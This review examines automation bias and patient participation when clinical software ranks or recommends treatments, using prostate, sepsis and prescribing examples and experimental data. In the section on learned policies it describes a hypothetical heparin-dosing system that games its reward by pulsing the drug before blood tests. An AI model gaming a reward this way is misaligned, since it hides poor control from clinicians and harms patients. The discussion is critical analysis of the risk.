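# Automation bias and patient participation when AI systems recommend or rank treatments

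## Treatment decisions, decision support and automation bias

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the time of a decision. Many systems warn about a drug interaction or estimate a risk. Some propose treatment, either as a single recommendation (a display that names one treatment to give) or as an option set (a display of two or more treatments, ranked or unranked). Much of the research on these systems concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. When the advice is about treatment, it can also affect the patient's part in the decision.

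Suppose a man of 66 has a small prostate cancer that has not spread, and the software his urologist uses recommends surgery to remove the prostate. Radiotherapy and active surveillance are also reasonable options. Active surveillance means regular tests, with treatment only if the cancer progresses. Surgery carries a higher risk of urinary leakage and erectile problems, and radiotherapy can irritate the bowel. Surveillance avoids these side effects for now, but he would need repeated tests and would have to live with an untreated cancer. Men with the same scan and biopsy results may want different treatments, since one might put up with considerable side effects to have the tumour out, while another would accept some uncertainty to keep his sex life. The software has this patient's scan and biopsy results, but it has no data on his preferences unless somebody has asked him and entered his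 answer.

### Diagnoses and preference-sensitive decisions

A second pathologist can check this man's diagnosis against the biopsy slide. Some diagnoses are harder to check. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) point out that experts label some conditions, including pneumonia, so inconsistently that a learning system has no firm truth to learn from. But a diagnosis is still either right or wrong, so researchers can count clinicians' diagnostic errors with and without software.

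The choice of treatment is a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that the options are all medically reasonable and the best one depends on how the patient values their outcomes. Parts of the decision are factual. For example, follow-up data can confirm or refute an estimate of how often surgery causes leakage. But if a man would have preferred surveillance when properly informed, no later observation will show that surgery was the right answer for him, even if the operation goes well. A system that still ranks surgery first relies on value weights, the stated or implied numbers that set how much each outcome counts in a ranking. The closest thing to a check is value concordance, the degree to which the chosen treatment fits the informed patient's own priorities, and measuring it requires asking the patient.

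Many treatment decisions depend little on the patient's preferences. A patient with bacterial meningitis needs antibiotics at once, and a doctor who rejects correct advice to give them makes a clear medical error. How many decisions depend on preferences is partly a matter of outlook. As Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017) observe in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, people who give more importance to individual preferences will see more decisions as depending on them.

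### Shared decision-making

In shared decision-making, clinician and patient choose together, after discussing the options and what matters to the patient. Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, set out to tighten a term that had been in loose use. They had in mind life-threatening illness, with several possible treatments and substantial uncertainty about how each would turn out. They proposed four characteristics:

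1. At least two people take part, the physician and the patient.
2. Both share information.
3. Both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment.
4. They reach an agreement on the treatment to carry out.

Building a consensus is the hard part. A urologist who explains surgery well and gets the patient's signature has only given the patient information, without building a consensus with them.

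The same group revised the framework in *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999), which separates the analytic steps of a treatment decision and allows for changes in approach during a consultation. The paper also compares the shared model with two others, the paternalistic (the physician decides) and the informed (the physician supplies the facts and the patient decides), and identifies approaches that lie between them. A recommendation that appears on the screen halfway through a conversation could plausibly shift the approach from shared to paternalistic.

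These descriptions of a good consultation don't explain how a busy clinician can hold one. *Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) proposes three conversational steps. In "choice talk" the clinician makes sure the patient knows that reasonable options exist, in "option talk" the clinician describes them, and in "decision talk" the two explore the patient's preferences and decide. For the 2017 revision, Elwyn and colleagues consulted 19 key informants, 153 members of interested communities and 316 clinicians from six specialties. They replaced choice talk with "team talk", in which the clinician says that there is a choice, offers support and asks about the patient's goals. Option talk became an explicit comparison of harms and benefits. One informant complained that a draft no longer made clear that there was a decision to make, which is also easy to miss when a screen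 shows a single recommendation. Later versions restored the point.

The model also distinguishes initial from informed preferences. A man who says "just take it out" on the day of his diagnosis has stated an initial preference. His informed preference, formed once he knows about leakage and surveillance, may differ. Clinicians can support this step with a patient decision aid, a tool that sets out options and outcomes and helps patients clarify their preferences. Elwyn and colleagues (2012) cited 86 randomized trials in which such support increased patients' knowledge, confidence in the decision and involvement in it. A system that stores what a patient said at intake may well be storing the initial preference.

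Participation means that the patient knows the options, states his priorities and influences the choice. In the prostate case, this would mean that the man could name radiotherapy and surveillance as possibilities, had told the urologist what he most wanted to keep or avoid, and could have received a different treatment if he had answered differently. Influence is the hardest of these to observe, because it depends on what would have been chosen if he had stated different priorities.

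Patients can participate without deciding alone. *Shared decision-making in Israel*, by Talya Miron-Shatz and colleagues, reports that most patients want an active part in choosing. Fineberg (2012), in *From shared decision making to patient-centered decision making*, replies that the patient's own wishes should determine how the decision is made, which may mean giving the physician full responsibility. A man who hears all three options and then asks his urologist to choose has taken part, but one who was never told about surveillance has not, even if the urologist asked for his agreement.

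Shared decision-making is not already routine in the clinics where software is introduced. Some clinicians say they routinely share decisions with patients, but according to Elwyn and colleagues, surveys of patients' experience generally do not support this.

### Kinds of system that propose treatments

The oldest kind of decision support follows rules that people wrote. If a patient takes a blood thinner and the doctor orders an antibiotic that interacts with it, the system shows an alert. Challen and colleagues credit rule-based systems with most of the practical impact so far, chiefly in safe prescribing, adherence to guidelines and simple risk scores. These systems behave predictably, and when a regulator withdraws a drug, someone can change the rule by hand.

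Outcome predictors use data on earlier patients to estimate the likelihood of events such as sepsis or death within a year. They don't recommend treatments, but their predictions can influence which treatment is chosen. Challen and colleagues describe how a system could predict a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, leading their doctors to offer palliative instead of curative treatment, so that the deaths that follow appear to confirm the prediction.

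Learned treatment policies recommend treatments directly. By 2019, systems were entering practice that combined a cancer patient's CT scan with data from previous patients to recommend a radiation plan that would spare nearby organs. Other researchers were testing reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches for the strategy that earns the highest numerical reward. One project applied it to starting doses of the blood thinner heparin, aiming to keep patients in the therapeutic range for as long as possible. Another applied it to blood glucose in septic patients, aiming to reduce deaths. The reward only approximates what is good for the patient. Challen and colleagues imagine a heparin system that learns to give a pulse of the drug just before each blood test, which produces good readings but poor control. They also warn that a policy learned from past records cannot easily adapt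 to a sudden change in practice, because no records of the new practice exist yet.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. A clinician can describe a case to an LLM assistant and ask what to do, even if nobody designed the assistant to recommend treatments. The wording of the question may determine whether the assistant gives a single recommendation or a set of options. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts laboratory analysers and monitors, which supply data for the clinician to interpret, with current AI systems, which supply interpretations that enter the clinician's deliberation directly.

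It is hard to say how many clinicians use such tools for treatment decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, and its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, puts use of AI in practice at 81%, up from 38% in 2023. According to the breakdown in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question had brought at least one AI application into their practice. The other 9 percentage points in the 81% figure are physicians who were unsure which applications their practice offers.

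The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Assistive diagnosis was at 17%, up from 12%. The survey has no separate figure for treatment recommendation. The closest category covers prediction of health risks, quality gaps and treatment outcomes, and about two in five of the physicians who considered it relevant to their work either used it already or expected to within the year. Summarising and recommending also overlap, since a physician who asks for a summary of the standard of care for a particular patient will often get a treatment recommendation. All these figures are self-reported.

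### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation psychology. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx's *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), 75% of the pilots followed the advice despite contrary instrument readings, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. *Automation bias*, a later study of pilots in simulated flights by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, attributed such errors to using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

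Automation bias includes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice from a system, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. In breast imaging, a radiologist might adopt the software's incorrect reading of a mammogram, or miss a visible cancer because the software did not mark it. Sánchez reviews reader studies in which accuracy fell sharply in both situations. In prescribing, a doctor makes a commission error by accepting a standard dose when kidney tests on the chart show the patient needs a lower one, and an omission error by missing an allergy noted in a letter because no alert appeared.

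Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked with Mosier, measured both errors in a laboratory task described in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights with 100 events that required a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate.

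| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 with no prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses, of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. Yet the group with the aid did better overall, because the aid was right most of the time. So a system can raise average performance and still cause errors users would not have made alone. The students put the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, so blind faith does not explain the result.

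Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. One explanation is that people save effort by relying on the machine's recommendation instead of checking the evidence themselves. Another is that they check the evidence but trust the machine over what they see. Jovchevski and colleagues call these weak and strong automation bias, respectively. The distinction matters for any remedy. Showing kidney test results next to the proposed dose may help a doctor who did not look at them, but it will do less for one who looked and still deferred to the machine.

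Complacency, a related term, means checking a system less when it seems dependable. Challen and colleagues describe it as worst when the system has generally been reliable and the user is handling several tasks near the end of a shift. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. They conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. That leaves the interface as a place to intervene, for instance through cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they see or accept advice. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, Parasuraman and Manzey's work also suggests that the bias grows when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis. A system that recommends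 a single treatment is this kind of aid.

People sometimes follow advice they should reject (overreliance), but they also reject advice they should follow (underreliance). Some people discount an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms them, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A design that only makes clinicians more suspicious could therefore replace overreliance with underreliance.

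### The quality of the choice and the patient's part in it

All of these terms assume that some evidence can contradict the system, as the pilots' instruments and the students' gauges could. Jovchevski and colleagues count following advice as automation bias only when evidence against it is accessible. If the software had recommended surgery for a man whose heart condition made the anaesthetic too dangerous, the evidence would be on the chart, and a urologist who followed the recommendation would commit a commission error. In the consultation described earlier, nothing on the chart counts against surgery. The man's views on leakage, sex and untreated cancer might, but they will not be in the record until somebody asks him. A study of accuracy would not count it as a mistake if the urologist accepted the recommendation without asking.

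*Artificial intelligence and the doctor-patient relationship* (2023) describes AI as changing a two-party relationship into a three-party one, and warns that some uses of AI may foster paternalism. The argument is conceptual and would need to be tested by observing consultations.

Studies of any system that recommends or ranks treatments therefore need to establish both whether its advice leads to medically better choices and whether patients still take part in making them. A system can succeed at one and fail at the other. Software might steer doctors away from a harmful drug while patients hear about only one of the remaining options, or a patient might have a full say in a discussion based on wrong risk figures. The two questions also require different research methods. In a vignette experiment, clinicians decide on written cases instead of treating real patients. Where experts agree on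 the correct answer, researchers can measure how often advice moves clinicians towards it or away from it. But no patient is there to ask about surveillance or change their mind, so evidence about participation has to come from studies that include patients.

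## How a system ranks treatments and whose values the ranking contains

Software that ranks treatments typically works in five steps:

1. It takes in data about the patient, such as age, test results and other illnesses.
2. It predicts one or more outcomes for each treatment.
3. It combines those outcomes into a single score for each treatment.
4. It sorts the treatments by score.
5. It displays the treatment at the top, or the first few.

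Follow-up data can test the predictions in step 2, but not the value weights used in step 3.

### A worked example

This example is invented, and its numbers do not describe any real treatment for prostate cancer. Suppose the urologist's software makes two predictions for the man of 66: his chance of being alive in ten years, and his chance of keeping his urinary and sexual function. For surgery the predictions are 0.97 and 0.55. For monitoring (active surveillance) they are 0.95 and 0.85. The software then calculates

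score = w × survival + (1 − w) × function

where w is a value weight between 0 and 1. At w = 1 only survival counts, and at w = 0 only function does.

| Weight on survival (w) | Surgery | Monitoring | First in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.900 | Monitoring |
| 0.9 | 0.928 | 0.940 | Monitoring |
| 0.9375 | 0.944 | 0.944 | Tie |
| 0.95 | 0.949 | 0.945 | Surgery |
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.950 | Surgery |

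Among 100 men like this one, surgery would leave 2 more alive after ten years and 30 fewer with their function intact. Surgery therefore ranks first only if survival counts more than 15 times as much as function. Since the two weights sum to 1, w, the weight on survival, must exceed 0.9375, leaving less than 0.0625 for function.

Two sensible men with identical scans could have weights on opposite sides of that threshold. If the developer had fixed w at 0.95, the system would recommend surgery to both, even if one man's own weight was 0.9. A urologist who saw only the word "surgery" could not tell that a slightly different weight would have reversed the ranking.

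Small errors in the predictions can also reverse the ranking. If the true survival figure for surgery were 0.96 instead of 0.97, w would have to exceed about 0.968 for surgery to come first. If it were 0.98, w would only have to exceed about 0.909. For a man with a weight of 0.95, an error of one percentage point could therefore change which treatment comes first, and a ranked list does not show that the scores were so close.

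### Predictions from earlier patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They often disagree about how much of each to give. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks these treatments with a fairly simple rule.

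The researchers trained a model on the records of 21,065 patients with probable sepsis, divided into four-hour periods. The model learned to turn each period into a list of numbers that represents the patient's condition, other illnesses, medications and treatment so far. Patients in a similar condition get similar lists. For a new patient, the software finds the 100 most similar cases and groups them by the treatment they received. The twelve possible treatments combine four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic to remove fluid) with three about vasopressors (none, one or several). For each treatment, the software calculates what share of the similar patients who received it died in hospital, and it ranks the treatment with the lowest share first.

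This system predicts only survival to discharge, so it has no w to set, and survival in effect gets all the weight. Kidney damage or lasting disability affects the ranking only if it also changes who dies in hospital.

The predictions depend on records that were never meant for this purpose and can be inconsistent or incomplete. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defend an earlier sepsis system, the AI Clinician, against its critics. In one of their databases, they found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of a single vasopressor, norepinephrine. They could not use data from many hospitals because those hospitals had not recorded how fast the drug pumps were running.

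Other information never reaches the record. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, point out that things nobody measured "simply do not exist for the AI", even if they matter to the patient.

Even accurate records can mislead because of confounding, which arises when the reason doctors chose a treatment also affects the outcome. Doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, so a helpful drug can look harmful. Here is an invented case with 80 similar patients, half of whom received a vasopressor:

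| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Looked very ill | 12 of 30 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Looked less ill | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| All | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The death rate is 10 percentage points lower with the drug in both groups. But doctors gave it mostly to the patients who looked very ill, so the totals make the drug seem dangerous. If nobody wrote down how the patients looked, the software has only the totals, and it ranks "no drug" first. Comparing a patient with similar earlier patients reduces this problem, since they will have had similar blood pressure and test results, but it can't correct for differences missing from the record.

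Confounding was part of the argument over the AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues calculated that a policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored better than what doctors had done. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the scoring method, when applied to this policy, discards the records of anyone who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest patients. They denied that their system had gained from the same effect, because on average it recommended higher vasopressor doses than doctors had given. This is a fair answer to the charge that the system favours doing nothing, but it doesn't rule out confounding among the patients who did receive drugs.

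Rare treatments are also hard to rank because few similar patients have received them. If 100 similar patients were spread evenly over twelve treatments, each treatment would have about eight, and one more death would raise its estimated risk by about 12 percentage points. Real patients will be spread less evenly, leaving even fewer for the unusual treatments. Sivaraman and colleagues found that their system did worse in complex cases, including those where the plausible treatments differed widely.

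### The AI Clinician's reward

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, so its ranking comes from a numerical reward. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), it assigns each patient to one of 750 states based on vital signs and laboratory results, and can choose among 25 treatment actions. The states are "memoryless", meaning two patients in the same state get the same recommendation however they got there.

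An algorithm then works out which action has the highest expected return in each state. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the 2018 paper that introduced the system, returns run from −100 to +100, and maximising them means maximising expected survival at 90 days. The developers restricted the system to actions that doctors took fairly often, but in 237 of the 750 states it still recommended an action that no more than 5% of patients had received. They called the system a proof of concept and said it was far from ready to direct drug doses.

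Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival as the reward because "this is what matters to patients". Critics had suggested short-term targets, such as keeping blood pressure above a set level. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival, and that doctors already give too much fluid to make the numbers look good. Trials can test the claim about blood pressure, but the claim about what matters to patients is a value judgement. It is a reasonable one for sepsis, where many patients are too ill to discuss their priorities, though it gives the same reward for a survivor who goes home well and one who needs dialysis for life.

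More recent systems use similar rewards with different time limits. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* gives +100 if the patient leaves hospital alive and −100 if the patient dies. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* gives +50 if the patient is alive at 28 days and −50 if not, with small adjustments along the way for changes in organ failure. A patient who went home after a week and died on day 40 would count as a survivor under both rewards, but as a death under the AI Clinician's.

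Developers can also reward short-term improvement. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes adding points every four hours when an index of the patient's risk of death goes down. This gives the algorithm more feedback to learn from, but also gives some weight to the kind of short-term measure that Komorowski and colleagues deliberately avoided.

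A reward that covers more than one outcome has to weight them against each other. In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, which concerns fluids and vasopressors during surgery, the reward is +15 if the patient has no kidney injury in the following three days and −15 otherwise, minus 1.75 for each time blood pressure is too low. Ignoring any discounting of later rewards, avoiding a kidney injury is therefore worth 30 points, as much as avoiding about 17 episodes of low blood pressure. These weights are a value judgment that clinicians may well find sensible, and they are the same for every patient.

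In longer-term treatment, patients have more chance to comment on the weights. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* describes a dosing system for polycythaemia vera, a slow-growing blood cancer in which the body makes too many blood cells. The reward adds up scores for three blood counts. For each count, the developers fixed weights of 10, 7 and 5 on different aspects of control, with the most weight on the level at the end of each treatment cycle. If platelets or white cells fall dangerously low, the reward is zero. The formula has no term for tiredness, itching or how the patient feels about the drug.

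### Watson for Oncology's colour groups

IBM's Watson for Oncology gave cancer doctors a graded list of treatments instead of a single recommendation. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) describes the process. The software extracted clinical details from the patient's record and prompted the doctor to check them. It then searched the published evidence, drawing on training by oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and sorted the treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended) groups, each of which could hold several treatments.

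Accounts differ on how Watson ranked treatments. According to McDougall, the ranking relied on statistics for disease-free survival and reflected the value of maximising lifespan. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* likewise states that Watson ranked treatments by length of life, not quality of life. But *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* calls the options "confidence-ranked".

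A treatment can extend disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, without extending life. A ranking by confidence might not directly measure any outcome for the patient. It could instead reflect which treatments the oncologists who trained the system would have chosen, and how they weighed different outcomes.

*Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* reports that when doctors selected one of the colour-coded treatments, the software displayed its survival rate and how often it caused adverse effects. A doctor could have used these figures to discuss the choice with a patient, but only after seeing which treatments were green.

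Choosing the cut-off points for colour groups is a further value judgement. Suppose that in the prostate example a treatment is green if its score is within 0.01 of the best. With w at 0.95, surgery and monitoring would both be green, but with w at 0.9, surgery would be 0.012 behind and turn amber. A patient told only about the green options would then hear only about monitoring.

### Language models and implied values

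An LLM can recommend a treatment without calculating a score. Its answer reflects patterns in its training text and later training in which developers reward some kinds of answer over others. It may mention survival rates, but it need not use a formula that combines them with other factors, so a urologist cannot look up how much weight survival was given.

The advice still favours some outcomes over others, and one can estimate how much by changing the numbers in a case. Suppose that, in the prostate example, an LLM recommends surgery when monitoring preserves function in 65% of men, but recommends monitoring when the figure is 75%. (These answers are invented.) If the model were using the formula above, its w would lie between about 0.83 and 0.91. A real test would need many cases and repeated questions, because an LLM may answer differently when the wording changes. For example, it could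 easily give different answers to questions about "the best chance of a cure" and "the best option for a man who values his sex life".

*Clinical AI needs visible value labels* proposes doing this kind of testing systematically. Evaluators would give an AI tool a library of written cases in which the right choice depends on values, and publish the results in a "Values In the Model" label. The label could show, for example, that a model's answers match what most insurers would choose but not what most patients would. This would help a hospital pick a model, but it would be less useful in a consultation because, as the article acknowledges, an individual patient may disagree with the majority of any group. The label is also still a proposal, so doctors cannot yet use it to see which values a particular LLM's advice contains.

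### The debate over value-flexible systems

McDougall argues that fixed rankings risk bringing back paternalism, with "computer knows best" in place of "doctor knows best". In McDougall's view, patients' own values should drive the ranking. Raising them after the list appears is not enough, because the patient can then only react to an order based on other people's values. Software that gave a single recommendation would be even more worrying. McDougall proposes value-flexible AI, which would adapt its ranking to each patient's values and encourage doctor and patient to discuss them.

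The prostate example supports much of this. With w fixed at 0.95, surgery ranks first for every man, and nothing on the screen prompts the urologist to ask whether the patient agrees with that weight. But the objection applies only when each treatment is better in some respect. If monitoring had the same survival rate as surgery and preserved function more often, no weight could put surgery ahead, and a fixed ranking would do no harm.

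"Paternalism" may not be the right word, either. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines it as acting in someone's best interests against their expressed preference, though it also warns of paternalism in systems that substitute programmers' values for patients'. A fixed weight doesn't override any preference the man has expressed, but it could mean he never gets the chance to express one.

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied to McDougall with three objections. One is that the argument confuses AI with machine learning. That objection does not affect the example, because a spreadsheet would produce the same ranking.

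Di Nucci also argues that machine learning is well suited to handling the diversity of patients' values, and certainly better placed to do so than overworked oncologists. The formula can reflect different values, since monitoring would move to the top if the urologist entered a weight of 0.9. But data on thousands of other men could at best provide a guess at the weight this patient would choose, so someone still has to ask him. Di Nucci and McDougall are closer on the design than they appear, since McDougall also wants software that takes in the patient's values.

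The remaining objection is that advice is different from a decision. Di Nucci sees Watson as a source of evidence-based advice that doctor and patient use to decide, and holds that respect for autonomy requires involving the patient only in the decision. In the example, the four probabilities are evidence of this kind, but the ranking is not, because it doesn't exist until someone has chosen w. If advice ought to be purely medical, as Di Nucci suggests, the software should display the probabilities without the ranking.

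Di Nucci also worries that including the patient's views would make the advice opaque. This would be a problem if the screen showed only "monitoring, 0.940", because the urologist could not tell how much of the result came from medical evidence and how much from the man's answers. Displaying the probabilities and the weight separately would largely solve it.

Di Nucci argues more persuasively that doctors also put pressure on patients by how they present options. A urologist who favours surgery is in effect applying a weight, and probably could not say what it is. Di Nucci hopes that the supposed neutrality of algorithms will help to counter this, while warning in a footnote that human bias can enter software. But no choice of w is neutral, since even setting it at 0.5 expresses the strong opinion that survival and function matter equally.

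Gerdes, in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, offers a different defence of ranked lists, arguing that too much information can undermine a patient's autonomy. With an unranked list, a patient might ask how treatment B compares with C, then how B compares with A, and so on until exhausted. This is a good argument when there are many options, since comparing every pair of the twelve treatments in the sepsis system would take 66 comparisons, while two treatments need only one. Gerdes also suggests that a ranking can reflect what a rational agent would consider in their best interest. This doesn't determine the ranking in the prostate example, because a rational man could have a weight on either side of 0.9375.

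Developers who want to avoid a fixed weight can display the probabilities and leave the weighing to doctor and patient, or ask for the patient's values first and rank accordingly. In cancer screening, if a program recommends a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer is above 70%, that threshold contains a judgement about how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy. Different women would want different thresholds.

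Both alternatives have drawbacks. Presenting probabilities is harder to fit into a short consultation, and the figures can look more exact than the data justify. Asking patients for their preferences first requires questions whose wording doesn't steer the answers. It also requires a default for patients who have no clear preference or would rather not state one, so a fixed weight again applies to them.

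A single weight may be too simple. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* imagines a patient, Alice, who prefers longer life to comfort only if chemotherapy would let her live to see her granddaughter born. A few extra months that ended before the birth would be worth little to her, so software that maximises years of life may not suit her, and no value of w can express her preference. The article concludes that knowing what a system optimises does not tell Alice's doctor whether to follow its recommendation.

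In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) make the dispute easier to measure. They distinguish how Watson presented its results, which might affect patients' autonomy in deciding, from how it produced its knowledge, which might affect what they call practical autonomy. They then suggest using value-congruence (also called value concordance), a measure from research on patient decision aids.

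In the prostate example, researchers could ask well-informed men for their weights, then count how many of those below 0.9375 had monitoring and how many of those above it had surgery. This would show whether a fixed ranking was leading men to treatments that did not suit them, which neither McDougall's argument nor Di Nucci's can establish. It would not show whether the men had any say in the decision. Suppose 80 men in 100 have weights below 0.9375, the software recommends monitoring to everyone, and the doctors always follow it. Value concordance would be 80%, though nobody had asked the men what they wanted before choosing their treatment.

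## What experiments in medicine show about automation bias

Most medical experiments on automation bias use problems with a known right answer, such as spotting a dangerous prescription or rating a mammogram. Researchers give clinicians advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong and record what the clinicians decide. These experiments test whether advice leads to medically better decisions, but not whether patients take part in them.

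### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measures are the rates of commission and omission errors. Neither rate shows bias by itself, since people also make mistakes without software. Suppose doctors miss 60 of 100 dangerous prescriptions when the software fails to show an alert. If they miss 50 with no software, the missing alerts account for only 10 of the 60. Researchers therefore need a comparison in which nobody gets advice.

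Researchers can also record each clinician's answer before and after the advice and count the switches from right to wrong. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) proposed this measure in a systematic review that is also titled *Automation bias*. It excludes clinicians who would have been wrong without the advice. But asking for a first answer makes clinicians think before they see the advice, which they might not do in practice if the recommendation is on the screen from the start. The measured rate also depends on the denominator. Studies often report these switches as a share of all cases, although wrong advice can cause one only when the first answer was right.

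For doses and other quantities, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 500 ml of intravenous fluid, the software recommends 1,000 ml, and she orders 750 ml. The weight of advice is (750 − 500) / (1,000 − 500) = 0.5, because she moved halfway to the recommendation. It would be 0 if she had kept to 500 ml, 1 if she had ordered 1,000 ml, and −0.2 if the recommendation had made her so suspicious that she cut the dose to 400 ml.

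*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) discusses some technical problems with the measure. It is undefined when the advice matches the initial answer, because the formula divides by zero. Researchers also often set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can hide the strongest reactions. As a rough guide, the paper cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners (GPs) estimating cancer risk with AI moved about 54% of the way.

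Researchers also have to know the right dose before they can tell whether a weight of 0.5 shows underreliance or overreliance. The doctor relied on the software too little if the patient needed 1,000 ml and too much if the patient needed 500 ml.

### When imperfect advice helps

Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is right and on what users do with it:

aided accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × w

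Suppose users are right 90% of the time when the advice is correct, 40% of the time when it is wrong, and 70% of the time without advice. If p is the share of advice that is correct, their accuracy with advice is 0.90p + 0.40(1 − p), which exceeds 70% only when p is above 0.60. Users would reach 85% accuracy if 90% of the advice were correct, but only 65% if half of it were, which is worse than having no advice.

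Advice helps when p is greater than (u − w) / (r − w), where u is unaided accuracy. Overreliance lowers w, and underreliance lowers r. If the users in the example caught enough of the bad advice to raise w to 0.60, advice would help whenever p exceeded one third.

The formula counts every error equally. A system could raise average accuracy by preventing many trivial mistakes while causing a few fatal ones. The formula also treats r and w as fixed, but users may check less as a system gets better.

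### Early reviews and prescribing experiments

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed research from several fields, including aviation and medicine, and kept 74 of the 13,821 papers they retrieved. They pooled four medical studies and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a commission error by 26% compared with no advice. So if 30 of 100 doctors would have made a mistake unaided, about 38 would make it with wrong advice. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the review found that rates of switching from a right answer to a wrong one ranged from 6% to 11% across medical fields.

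The review's rates are now mainly of historical interest because it came out long before LLMs. The possible remedies it lists are more relevant today. They include training, making users accountable, changing where advice appears on the screen, showing how confident the system is, and giving information instead of a recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey had already doubted that training would work.

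Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), tested 26 British GPs on 20 written prescribing cases each. For each case, the GPs chose a prescription, saw the software's advice and could then change their answer. The advice was right 70% of the time. Across all 520 answers, accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. The GPs changed 13.1% of the answers from wrong to right and 5.2% from right to wrong.

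The 5.2% figure makes automation bias look rarer than it was because it is a share of all 520 cases. Only about 156 cases came with wrong advice, and the GPs' first answer would have been right in about half of those. Of the roughly 79 right answers that wrong advice could have changed, about 27, or a third, changed from right to wrong.

If the helpful switches in Goddard's figures followed right advice and the harmful ones followed wrong advice, then in the accuracy formula r is roughly 0.69 and w is roughly 0.33. The GPs' unaided accuracy was 0.504, so advice would have helped them as long as it was right more than about 48% of the time. This threshold is low because the GPs often chose badly by themselves.

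Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, studied the alerts that appear when a doctor enters a prescription. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to use a simulated system to prescribe for nine patients described in writing. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was unsafe for them. In some cases the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In others it correctly flagged the unsafe medicine. In the rest it failed to flag the unsafe medicine and put a false alert on a safe one.

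| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check alerts against the built-in drug reference. The reference was easy to open from the prescribing screen and contained the right answer. Even so, a false alert made most students withhold a medicine the patient needed. The 8.3% in the table are cases of underreliance, in which students overrode a correct alert.

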